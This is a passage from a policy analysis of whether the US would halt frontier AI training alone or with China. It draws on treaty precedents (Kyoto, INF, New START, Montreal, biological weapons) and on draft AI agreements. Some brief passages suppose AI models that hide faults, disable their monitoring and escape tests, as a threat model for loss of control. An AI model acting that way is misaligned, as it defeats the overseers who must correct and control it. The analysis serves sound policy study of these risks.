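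Senators agreed less than the unanimous vote suggests. The resolution was only a statement of opinion, so they risked little by supporting it, and advocates of climate action such as John Kerry and Paul Wellstone voted for it. Senators could vote yes whether they wanted every country to cut emissions or none to. In *Statement of Senator Robert C. Byrd*, Byrd appealed to both groups by warning that the treaty could damage American industry and still fail to address the threat to the environment.

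### How Kyoto failed without a vote

The negotiators in Kyoto did not meet the Senate's first condition. The United States accepted a target 7% below its 1990 emissions, while developing countries accepted no targets. The Clinton administration signed the protocol anyway in November 1998. In *Statement by Vice President Gore*, Gore (1998) noted that signing "imposes no obligations on the United States" and promised not to seek ratification without "meaningful participation" by key developing countries. This test was looser than the Senate's, since participation could mean less than accepting a scheduled limit on emissions. Even so, Clinton left office without submitting the treaty to the Senate.

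President George W. Bush then rejected the protocol. In his *Letter to Members of the Senate on the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), he objected that it exempted "80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. He cited the Senate's 95–0 vote as proof of a consensus against the protocol.

The same letter suggests that Bush had other objections besides scope, and that scope was not the main one. He also refused to make American power plants cut their carbon dioxide emissions, because a cap would push them from coal to gas and raise electricity prices. That argument did not depend on China's obligations. Bush would probably have opposed cuts as deep as Kyoto's even if China had accepted them too.

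### Russian cheating and Chinese missiles

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. China, which never joined the treaty, built a large force of them. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told senators that about 90% of China's missiles were of the banned type, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Harris added that the United States had no such weapons because it followed the treaty "religiously, as we should".

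The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019) dates the first American finding of a Russian violation to 2014. The finding concerned a cruise missile now called the 9M729, which Russia said could not fly far enough to break the treaty.

Trump made both complaints when he announced in October 2018 that he would leave the INF Treaty. He told reporters that if Russia and China were building these missiles while the United States kept to the treaty, "that's unacceptable" (Arms Control Association's *Trump to Withdraw U.S. From INF Treaty*). Two days later he cited Russian violations as his reason for ending the agreement and added that China "should be included" (*Remarks in an Exchange With Reporters Prior to Departure for Houston, Texas*, 2018).

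The U.S. government's formal case for withdrawing from the INF Treaty mentioned only Russia. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called Russia "solely responsible", the Arms Control Association reported, and the U.S. Department of Defense (2019) described the withdrawal as a direct result of Russian violations. This case was easier to make to allies than one based on China's missiles, because China was not bound by the treaty and had not violated it. NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the finding against Russia in December 2018, although Germany's foreign minister had called the treaty an important pillar of European security, and Japanese officials called the withdrawal undesirable.

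China was free to build the banned missiles for all 31 years of the INF Treaty, and for most of that time the United States stayed in without much complaint. General Paul Selva, the second-ranking American officer, thought new ground-based missiles against China were unnecessary because aircraft and ships could already reach the same targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump's Counterproductive Decision to "Terminate" the INF Treaty*. Supporters of land-based missiles replied that ships and aircraft were more expensive, more vulnerable and already busy.

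Trump said he would give up intermediate-range missiles only if Russia and China both did, so Russian compliance alone might not have satisfied him. Within days of the withdrawal, Defense Secretary Mark Esper was discussing placing such missiles in Asia. He said this should not surprise China, since more than 80% of its own inventory was intermediate-range (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette). In 2024 the US Army took a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines.

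The United States probably would not have left the INF Treaty when it did without Russian cheating, which gave it a legal argument and the support of allies. China's growing arsenal made Washington less interested in repairing the treaty.

Russia had disliked the treaty's scope for longer. In October 2007 President Vladimir Putin told American officials that Russia would find it hard to stay in the treaty unless it became universal, because other countries had the missiles it banned (Agence France-Presse, 2007). His top general publicly disagreed within the week, warning of irreversible consequences (RIA Novosti, *Russian military chief says no need to give up INF Treaty*, 2007). Moscow and Washington jointly proposed a wider treaty at the United Nations that year, but neither put much effort into it.

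According to the United States, Russia was already developing the banned missile by then. A state that resents its neighbours being free of a treaty's limits can therefore stay in the treaty and cheat. If the United States and China agreed to an AI halt, a strong developer in a third country would similarly give both of them a motive to train in secret.

### Demands for equal limits

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat and his party's leading critic of arms control, put the demand for equal limits into American law in 1972. The SALT I interim agreement had frozen the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, leaving the USSR with about 2,350 and the United States with 1,710. Jackson's amendment asked the president to seek a later treaty that would not set lower limits for the United States than for the USSR.

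President Nixon backed the amendment, and the interim agreement passed easily. Senators could tolerate the unequal limits because they would soon expire and because American missiles were more advanced, with several warheads that could each hit a different target. A developer-specific halt of a few months is similar in some ways, since it would be temporary and would usually leave the United States ahead. The Jackson amendment suggests that the Senate might accept such an arrangement once, as a first step, and then insist on equal terms in any later agreement.

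Equal limits did not guarantee approval either. SALT II, signed in 1979, set the same ceiling on launchers for the United States and the Soviet Union, but the US Senate never voted on it.

New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each. When the Senate approved it in 2010, China had a few hundred warheads and its absence from the treaty was a minor issue. By 2025 China had about 600 and was quickly adding more.

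New START expired on February 5, 2026. Its terms allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, but Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called instead for a better treaty, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that arms control now had to include China. Russia had also suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped inspections, so China was one of two reasons for letting the limits lapse, as it had been for leaving the INF Treaty.

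The limits on the United States and Russia had hardly changed since 2010, but the country outside them had grown. If AI followed that pattern, a one-sided halt would start in a bad position, because the unbound rival would be only about six months behind when the halt began.

### Why the Montreal Protocol passed

The Montreal Protocol restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. It let developing countries delay their cuts by ten years, yet the US Senate approved it unanimously in March 1988. It would have failed a strict reading of the test that the Senate set for Kyoto nine years later.

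The delay was narrower than Kyoto's exemption. It applied only to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year, a fraction of American use, and it had an end date, after which they had to go below that limit.

The Montreal Protocol required members to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later products that contained them. A country that stayed out to win business would lose its best customers. In 1990 the members added a fund to help developing countries pay to switch to other chemicals, and China and India joined soon afterwards. Members of an AI agreement could similarly sell advanced chips only to each other, but Washington already withholds them from China and would have to offer to restore some access.

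The Montreal Protocol also suited American industry. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, was well placed to sell the replacements, and ten days after the Senate vote it announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. A leading AI developer would be in DuPont's position only if it alone had a training method that kept its models below the threshold for a halt. The halt would then stop only its rivals. Without such a method, the leader would have nothing to sell in place of the model it had to stop training.

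### Putnam's two-level game

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a game on two levels. Governments bargain with each other, and each also bargains at home with the legislators, officials and interest groups whose approval it needs. Putnam used the term "win-set" for the range of deals that could pass in a country. Two governments can conclude a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

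The earlier worked example, in which the American lead starts at eight months, can show how the scope of a halt interacts with the rules for approving it. Suppose everyone judges a halt by the lead it leaves. The 60th most willing senator, whose vote would secure a statute, would accept a lead as short as six months. The 67th, whose vote would secure a treaty, insists on at least eight. Beijing rejects any lead above six. These positions are invented but consistent with what each side has said.

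| Halt | US lead afterwards | 60 senators | 67 senators | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 8 months | Accept | Accept | Rejects |
| Developer A only | 6 months | Accept | Reject | Accepts |
| All US developers | 2 months | Reject | Reject | Accepts |

No halt in the table can become a treaty, but a halt for Developer A alone could still take effect through an executive agreement and a statute. The legal route can therefore matter as much as the terms.

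Negotiators can also widen a win-set by adding something to the deal. The 67th senator might accept a smaller American lead in return for more military computing power, and Beijing might accept a larger one in return for chips.

As the economist Thomas Schelling had noticed earlier, a negotiator with a small win-set can use it to refuse a concession, by pointing to a legislature that would never approve it. The Byrd–Hagel resolution gave American negotiators this argument in Kyoto, but developing countries still refused to accept limits. The tactic works only on a counterpart who would rather concede than lose the deal, and China had little to lose if the United States stayed out of Kyoto. China has more at stake in AI if its leaders fear American models, but threatening to reject a halt has little effect on a government that has not asked for one.

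### Why hawkish presidents win approval more cheaply

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) concludes that dovish presidents can get arms control treaties approved but have to make larger concessions than hawkish ones, usually by agreeing to more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't restrict. The paper tests a version of the common claim that only Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, could have opened relations with China.

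Their explanation starts from what senators don't know. The president has better information than most of them about whether the other country will comply. In the model, each politician judges a level of military effort by this formula:

*U* = (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*)

Here *m* is the share of national resources that goes to the military, *f* is the rival's share, and *g* measures how much the politician cares about power abroad compared with spending at home, so a hawk has a high *g*.

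Suppose both countries spend 10% and a treaty would cut both to 5%. If both comply, the balance of power stays the same and everyone gains. If the rival cheats and keeps spending 10%, the home country's share of power falls from a half to a third. A politician would then still prefer the treaty only if their *g* is below 0.3, because only then do the savings outweigh the lost power.

Senators can infer from a hawkish president's signature that the rival will probably comply, since a hawk would not have signed otherwise. They learn much less from a dove's signature. A dovish president therefore needs an informed and more hawkish senator to vouch for the treaty, and that senator can ask for something in return. The endorsement remains useful even when colleagues know the president made concessions to get it, because a hawk would demand much more to endorse an unsafe deal.

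Kreps and colleagues then compared two pairs of treaties, each with one Republican and one Democratic president.

| Treaty | President | What the president gave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon | A new submarine and bomber, which the administration wanted anyway | Approved 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | About 4% growth in defence spending instead of 3% | Withdrawn |
| SORT, 2002 | George W. Bush | Very little | Approved unanimously |
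| New START, 2010 | Obama | About $85 billion over ten years for nuclear modernisation | Approved 71–26 |

Carter came closer to getting SALT II ratified than the result suggests. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat whom colleagues trusted on defence, was leaning towards the treaty until the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 made the USSR look too dangerous for any deal. Obama courted the Republican senator Jon Kyl for more than a year without winning his support for New START, but another Republican, Bob Corker, supported it on much the same terms.

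The case studies are more persuasive than the overall record. Of the 15 major arms control agreements the study lists, Republican presidents signed nine, and all nine won approval. Democrats signed six, and two of those failed, SALT II and the test ban treaty. If two failures were distributed at random among the 15 agreements, both would be agreements signed by Democrats about one time in seven, so the difference could easily be chance.

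The theory suggests that Trump could win support for an AI halt more easily than a president who had always wanted one. Senators who remembered his talk of winning would take his signature as evidence that the deal protected the American lead. A president who had campaigned for a slowdown would need endorsements from hawks, and might have to exempt military models to get them.

Those payments could lead the foreign state to reject the deal. In the model, the foreign state's concession is fixed, and the USSR and Russia did not object to the spending that Carter and Obama offered. But China might well object if the Senate demanded a large increase in military AI in exchange for approving a training halt.

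The model also leaves out companies and voters. That omission was reasonable for nuclear weapons. In a December 2010 poll, 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about New START. AI has richer lobbyists and gets far more public attention, so a president would have to satisfy more groups than one hawkish senator could represent.

### Whether reciprocity decides such votes

Politicians who say they reject an agreement because it leaves a rival unbound may have another reason that they would rather not give in public. *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger 2018) makes this argument about climate policy. Scholars usually explain weak climate policy by free riding, in which each country waits for others to bear the cost. Aklin and Mildenberger reviewed statistics, archives and interviews with officials and found the evidence for this explanation weak. They give more weight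 to conflict within each country between the groups that gain from a policy and those that lose.

Kyoto's history after 2001 supports the view that domestic politics mattered more than reciprocity. The European Union and Japan ratified the protocol in 2002, although the United States had rejected it and China had no limits under it. If reciprocity had been decisive, the EU and Japan should have dropped out. Bush's refusal to cap emissions from American power plants also fits a domestic explanation, since coal companies and their customers would have borne the cost whatever China did.

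The Kigali Amendment extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, the warming gases that had replaced CFCs, and scheduled China's first cut for 2029, ten years after the first American one. In 2022 US senators complained about this gap and unanimously adopted a statement that China was not a developing country, but they then approved the amendment, with 21 Republicans in favour. American chemical companies wanted it because they made the next generation of substitutes. As with the Montreal Protocol, industry support outweighed the equally uneven scope.

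Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, disputed this critique of free riding. The critique assumes that free-riding models predict that countries will copy each other's policies and do nothing without a formal agreement, but such a model need not predict either. A country may cut its emissions as far as its own benefit justifies and still do less than it would under a treaty, so European action after 2001 doesn't prove that Europeans ignored what others did.

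Even if Aklin and Mildenberger are right about climate, their finding applies only partly to AI. Cutting emissions alone costs Europe money but gives China little power over it, whereas if the United States halted training alone, its main loss would be China's gain. Officials therefore have much stronger reason to care about reciprocity on AI, as they did on missiles.

The domestic explanation still helps account for the companies' positions. Most leading developers asked for a slowdown in September 2026 and Nvidia opposed it, which roughly fits their interests if the slowdown bound all the developers and reduced demand for chips. A halt that bound only the leading developer would turn it from a supporter into an opponent, and it could then cite competition from China when lobbying Congress against the halt.

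An experiment could measure how much the public cares about reciprocity. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments in ten major carbon-emitting countries on how conditional climate pledges affect opinion. A similar study of AI could describe the same six-month halt to every respondent, but tell half that Chinese developers would also stop and half that they would not. The difference in support would show how many supporters of a halt would abandon it if China kept training.

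## Biological weapons and gain-of-function research, where the US stopped first

The United States has several times stopped dangerous biological work without asking a rival to stop too. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, and in 2014 and 2025 the government stopped funding experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous. These decisions are the strongest evidence that states sometimes stop alone. But each time, officials thought the country was giving up very little, which is harder to believe about halting frontier AI training.

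### Nixon's review of biological weapons

When Nixon took office, the United States had spent about 25 years developing biological weapons, which spread disease among people, animals or crops. The Vietnam War had increased public criticism of them. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird expected more criticism and asked for a policy review in April 1969, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001). The president's science advisers wanted to end the offensive programme and destroy the stocks. The biologist Matthew Meselson sent Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser and a former Harvard colleague, studies arguing that the weapons were risky and of little use.

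In October the staff of the National Security Council summarised the review. Germ weapons were cheap, and a small amount could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could confine the effects or reliably predict them. Retaliation with germs would come too late, because it took time to detect an attack and more time to infect the enemy. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would probably make germs redundant. The staff concluded that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility". The Defense Secretary's office recommended keeping only defensive research, and every other agency agreed except the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Nixon therefore overruled the Joint Chiefs, but he had the support of the Pentagon's civilian leaders.

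The same review covered chemical weapons, which Nixon kept. His decision, in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), followed officials' view that the military value of chemical weapons was very different from that of biological weapons.

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet programme, as US officials saw it | Little known | Stronger than the American one in Europe |
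| Speed of effect | Slow | Very fast |
| Military purpose | None clearly defined | Deterring a chemical attack or answering it in kind |
| Nixon's decision | Give up all use and dispose of the stocks | Never use first, but keep an arsenal |

Nixon announced the decision on November 25 in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), saying that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He promised that American intelligence would keep watching other countries' programmes. The secret memorandum also allowed research into offensive uses of germs where defence required it.

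The low estimate of the weapons' value may not fully explain the decision. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that Nixon ended the programme just as it had finally succeeded. Meselson and others also argued that a country with a large nuclear arsenal shouldn't show poorer countries how to make a cheap substitute. A leading AI developer could reason similarly if rivals can steal or copy its most dangerous models.

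### The treaty and the secret Soviet programme

Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons alone, and Nixon's decision allowed the US to support it. The USSR objected until 1971. The US and USSR then negotiated a text that left out the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

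At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, calls it the largest and most sophisticated any nation has undertaken. Soviet scientists used genetic engineering to try to combine viruses and to make germs that standard tests would not recognise. They also seem to have learned from the abandoned US programme, since one Soviet bomblet closely resembled a declassified American design.

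American intelligence about the programme was poor throughout the 1970s. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. From 1984 the US government told Congress every year that the USSR was violating the treaty. In 1989 a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the programme. Soviet officials still decided to keep hiding it, according to History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*.

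Russian officials confirmed the programme at a meeting in Moscow in September 1992 (Dybvik, *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program*, 1992). Russia later went back to denying that the programme had existed. An American compliance report has accused Russia of still running an offensive programme (The Washington Times, April 2025).

The USSR violated the treaty for nine years before the US began its annual reports, and for 17 years before Moscow admitted it. A secret AI training run could change the balance within months.

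The United States did not rebuild its biological arsenal when it learned that the Soviet Union was cheating, although the Biological Weapons Convention lets a member withdraw with three months' notice. American biological weapons would have done little to protect Americans from Soviet ones. A country can keep to a halt despite a rival's cheating if the forbidden weapon has little value to it. The United States would be less likely to keep to an AI halt, because secret Chinese training would erode a lead that it values.

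Nixon hoped that the American example would contribute to understanding between nations, but for that, rivals had to believe that the US had really stopped. In the late 1960s the US government had fed the USSR false hints of a secret American biological programme, which Leitenberg and Zilinskas call "a horrendous mistake". A Senate investigation then revealed in 1975 that the CIA had kept a small stock of anthrax and other agents in violation of Nixon's ban. Wampler suggests that such revelations probably helped motivate the Soviet programme. Moscow had approved the programme's expansion four years before the 1975 revelation, so the CIA's stock can't explain why the expansion began, but it gave Soviet officials a reason to disbelieve American denials. Chinese officials might similarly doubt an American AI halt that nobody could inspect, especially if it exempted military projects.

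In 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected a protocol that would have added monitoring to the Biological Weapons Convention. The administration doubted that monitoring would work and worried that it would expose defensive research and confidential business information.

### The funding pause of 2014–17

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. It became controversial in 2012, after one group in the Netherlands and another in the United States enabled the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread between mammals, as Akst recalls in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. Supporters say such experiments show which natural viruses could cause a pandemic, while critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start one.

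Accidents prompted the government to act. In 2014 workers at a federal laboratory in Atlanta may have been exposed to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox were found in a government storeroom near Washington. On October 17 the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments reasonably expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause the severe diseases SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air.

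The pause had generous exceptions. Researchers could still track and test natural viruses and run computer models, and the head of a funding agency could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. According to an official question-and-answer sheet (U.S. Government, 2014), the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, initially identified 18 projects that might be affected. The government stopped work under contracts but asked researchers with existing grants, and laboratories that received no federal money, to stop voluntarily.

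The American pause left foreign laboratories free to continue. In 2013 a team in Harbin, China, had published experiments with hybrid bird flu viruses that spread between guinea pigs. Neither official document mentions a risk of falling behind foreign scientists. Officials were comparing the benefits of the experiments with the chance of an accident, and a rival's progress hardly affected that comparison.

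The government expected to finish its review in less than a year, but the pause lasted 38 months. It ended on December 19, 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a procedure for reviewing such experiments before funding them. By then NIH had exempted ten of the 21 projects affected. A government considering a six-month AI halt should therefore allow for a much longer one, particularly if the halt ends only when officials agree on a new safety policy.

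### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which described dangerous gain-of-function research as a threat to American lives. Many in his administration believed that the COVID-19 pandemic had started with a laboratory accident in China. The order ended federal funding for such research in countries like China and Iran (White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research*, 2025), but China could still fund the work itself.

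At home, the order gave the White House science office 120 days to replace a 2024 oversight policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. That policy had been due to take effect the day after the order. The replacement came out in July 2026, about ten months late.

According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* in the Chinese magazine 科技导报 (2026), the policy bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, whereas earlier rules mostly required extra review. The banned work includes helping a pathogen spread or evade the immune system, reviving extinct pathogens such as the 1918 influenza virus, and creating "mirror life", microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. An independent board will review doubtful cases, and violators can lose federal life-science funding for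 up to five years. Agencies had 120 days to write detailed guidance. In August NIH (2026) also proposed broader laboratory safety rules covering all biohazards, with public comments due by October 19.

The new policy keeps on hold 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025. About half concern tuberculosis, which critics consider a poor fit for the policy because it spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called the 2014 pause "really excellent news", according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*, but he thought the 2026 policy could prove either too loose or too strict. A vague trigger for halting AI training could likewise stop harmless training while missing a dangerous model.

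The policy is especially relevant to AI because Trump approved it two months before he refused to help AI companies slow down. He was willing to ban one kind of American research while China remained free to continue it, so he has no general objection to the US stopping first.

### How far frontier AI meets the same conditions

In all three cases, officials feared that the country's own work could harm Americans, because germs could spread beyond their target or viruses could escape from American laboratories. Frontier AI increasingly poses the same kind of risk to the country developing it, as OpenAI's accidents in 2026 showed.

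A unilateral halt, however, does more to prevent laboratory accidents than to prevent dangerous AI. Suppose ten laboratories, five of them American, each have a 1% chance per year of releasing a dangerous virus. The chance of at least one release is about 9.6% a year, and closing the American laboratories cuts it to about 4.9%, even if the other five keep operating. Some AI risk works the same way, because each training run gives another model a chance to escape. But rivals can also reach the same dangerous ability later. In the worked example, the best Chinese developer reaches the trigger in month eight, so even a permanent American halt would delay the first model to pass it by only eight months.

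Frontier AI fits the second condition poorly. Most of Nixon's officials saw little military advantage in biological weapons, and none of the 2014 documents described the virus experiments as a source of military power, but Hegseth wants the armed forces to adopt new AI models quickly. Allowing only defensive work would not solve this problem. Researchers can develop a vaccine without stockpiling weapons, but a model that finds flaws in American networks so engineers can repair them can usually find flaws in foreign networks too.

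These halts also did not hurt a national champion. The biological weapons programme ran mainly in government facilities, such as Fort Detrick in Maryland, parts of which the government later converted to civilian research. The virus pauses affected scattered university laboratories. A halt at OpenAI or Anthropic would hurt investors, employees and paying customers, all of whom could lobby against it. Even the developers that favoured a slowdown wanted it to cover their competitors.

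Stopping the work was also legally easier in biology because the US government was paying for it, so a president could withhold the money. The government needs help from Congress to extend the 2026 policy to privately funded research, and private money pays for nearly all frontier AI training.

### Whether an uncontrollable model is useless to its owner

The best argument for applying the 1969 precedent to AI is that a model its owner can't control is no more useful than an uncontrollable germ. An army can't plan an attack with a system that may choose its own targets, and a company can't sell one that may attack its customers. If officials believed this, they would lose little by halting such a model, even if a rival continued. They might expect the rival's model to harm the rival most.

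Nixon's advisers opposed biological weapons because they thought the weapons were uncontrollable, acted too slowly, and were redundant given nuclear weapons. The last two reasons don't apply to AI, because models act within seconds and the United States has no other weapon that can do what the best hacking model does.

Officials also have reason to see an AI model's disobedience as a fault that engineers can fix. A contagious disease spreads by nature, whereas developers can retrain a model, restrict its access or monitor it. Most models follow instructions most of the time, and officials see them do useful work every day. Hegseth has already judged imperfect alignment a smaller risk than delay. That judgment could be disastrous if a model hides its faults until it can escape, but it explains why the Pentagon may not stop even if warned that it could lose control of a model.

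The Soviet programme also shows that rivals may not agree about what is useless. Soviet officials worked with the same unpredictable germs and spent two decades trying to improve them. Chinese officials could likewise treat an American halt as a chance to solve the control problem first.

Governments should therefore find a one-sided halt easier to accept when a model's disobedience triggers it than when its hacking ability does. If a model repeatedly disables its monitoring and escapes from tests, American officials may come to see it as Nixon's advisers saw anthrax. They are more likely to treat a model that breaks into foreign networks on command like the nerve gas that Nixon kept.

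## Draft AI agreements that make halts simultaneous or conditional

Researchers have drafted several agreements under which the United States and China would halt AI training together. None of the main drafts relies on halting only the leading developer, though two would let officials stop a single company's work. No government has adopted any of them, but they address terms that negotiators would have to settle, especially when the halt starts and how a party can withdraw.

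### Who would have to stop

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published the most complete text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and think AI companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. Their draft would ban new training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, and retraining of existing models with more than 10²³ operations. Companies could keep selling the models they already had. Leading Chinese models had passed the limit for new training runs by 2025 (DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations), so developers in China and the United States would have to stop at the same time.

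Plan A, proposed in July 2026, would let models get much better before stopping their development. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) says that under the plan the two governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. That pause level resembles the ceiling that would suit Beijing.

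In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) starts from a similar limit on computing power and focuses on how the agreement should end. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries sign while some weaker states do not.

| | Scher and colleagues | Plan A | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | All member states, led by the United States and China | The United States and China | NATO countries and China |
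| What starts the halt | Entry into force; the limit then applies to every run | Reaching the level of top human experts | Entry into force of a compute limit |
| Do all stop at once? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planned end | None fixed | 2040 | After five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Notice to leave | 12 months, and the state gives up its large chip clusters | Not part of the published timetable | 4 months |

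*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "compute pause button", a set of controls on chips that would make training above a limit difficult anywhere in the world. The proposal is a design for enforcing a halt rather than a treaty text.

Most of these proposals limit computing power instead of testing for dangerous abilities. Scher and colleagues would prefer a limit based on abilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Such a limit would also take effect only once a dangerous model exists, when governments have to control its use as well as further training. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of. They would use tests only to adjust the computing limit, for example when a model matches earlier ones using fewer operations.

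A compute limit should be easier for the leader to accept than a capability trigger, because it binds the follower from the first day. Its main weakness is that it goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would have needed nine times as many at the start. To prevent this, their draft would ban research into better training methods, a much greater demand on a country than stopping a few large runs.

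A 2025 proposal for a conditional AI safety treaty, by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, comes closer to a developer-specific halt. Developers above a compute threshold would have to pass audits, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause work it judged too risky, regardless of what rivals were doing. The strongest objection is again sovereignty, since a partly foreign body would usually be stopping an American company.

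Scher and colleagues include a similar power for smaller runs. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and an international technical body could pause one that showed worrying abilities. Either government could veto the body's decisions. China could therefore prevent an American run of that size from starting, but the United States could apparently veto an order to pause one that had started.

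They argue against stopping only the leader because others would carry on. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Even if the United States and China both halted, a developer in a third country might catch up in only a couple of years, so their draft would deny chips to states that stayed out.

### When the halt would take effect

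The INF Treaty took effect on the day the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged ratification documents, so neither had to comply before the other. A two-country AI treaty could use the same method. A treaty with more members would have to specify which states must ratify before it takes effect. If the list included every state with many advanced chips, any of them could delay the halt, as the requirement that 44 specific states ratify has kept the test ban treaty from taking effect. A shorter list would reduce that risk, but the states left off it could keep training in the meantime.

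The closing articles of the draft by Scher and colleagues outline one possible path in six stages and set no required number of ratifications. Washington and Beijing begin with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. They then open secure channels and tell each other in advance about major training runs. Next they negotiate limits and test ways of checking chip use. Large-scale training stops only in the fourth stage. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then developing superintelligence safely.

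The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 would fit into the second stage, but neither government has promised advance notice of training runs. The early stages are easy to accept because they leave the leading country's advantage unchanged, so success in them is weak evidence that either government would accept the fourth stage. Verification is another obstacle. Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most methods needed years of research.

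A starting date known in advance also encourages developers to rush through training runs before it, as countries rushed through nuclear tests before the 1958 halt. The country with more chips would gain the most from the weeks before the halt. Negotiators could reduce the problem by freezing the size of new runs from the day of signing, but the United States would then be limiting its developers before the Senate had voted on the agreement.

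Plan A's supporters doubt that governments will agree to it. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports that individual authors gave it a 3–15% chance of happening, and that their analysis gave the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these figures imply a roughly 2–8% chance that governments adopt Plan A and it works for a decade. Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. This is a fair criticism of the forecast, but a plan can still be useful if a crisis changes what governments want.

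### How a party could leave

The American–Soviet START treaty of 1991 required six months' notice to withdraw, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement, based on the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement started building one, the members could give notice and be free to train by the time the data centre was ready.

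Four months' notice is too long if the threat is cheating by a member that already has the chips. In the earlier worked example, the United States starts eight months ahead and would lose half its lead while waiting out the notice. A 12-month notice would let China overtake it.

Scher and colleagues deliberately make leaving harder still. A departing state would have to hand over its large chip clusters or disable them under supervision, so it could not respond to cheating by restarting its own training. Other members would instead try to stop the cheater, first with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on its AI facilities. Members would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression.

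This follows from the belief that superintelligence built by anyone could kill everyone, so a second country joining the race adds to the danger. A government that mainly fears losing its lead would see the terms differently. It is hard to imagine the US Senate or the Chinese leadership agreeing that a nuclear-armed rival may lawfully bomb their country's data centres.

A snapback clause, like the one Congress wrote in 1992, could release a party before the full notice period ends. General treaty law also allows a party to suspend an agreement after a serious breach by the other side. Neither option would settle who decides whether a party has cheated.

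Finke also plans for the agreement to end if it succeeds. None of the past treaties in that study defined the conditions that would make its limits unnecessary. Finke would give a new organisation five years to propose such conditions, covering catastrophic misuse, social disruption and AI that escapes control. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end.

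A fixed term should make approval easier, as it did for the unequal limits of SALT I. But companies would know when to have new training runs ready. Any party that wanted to resume could also reject every proposed condition and the extension.

### How long a secret training run needs
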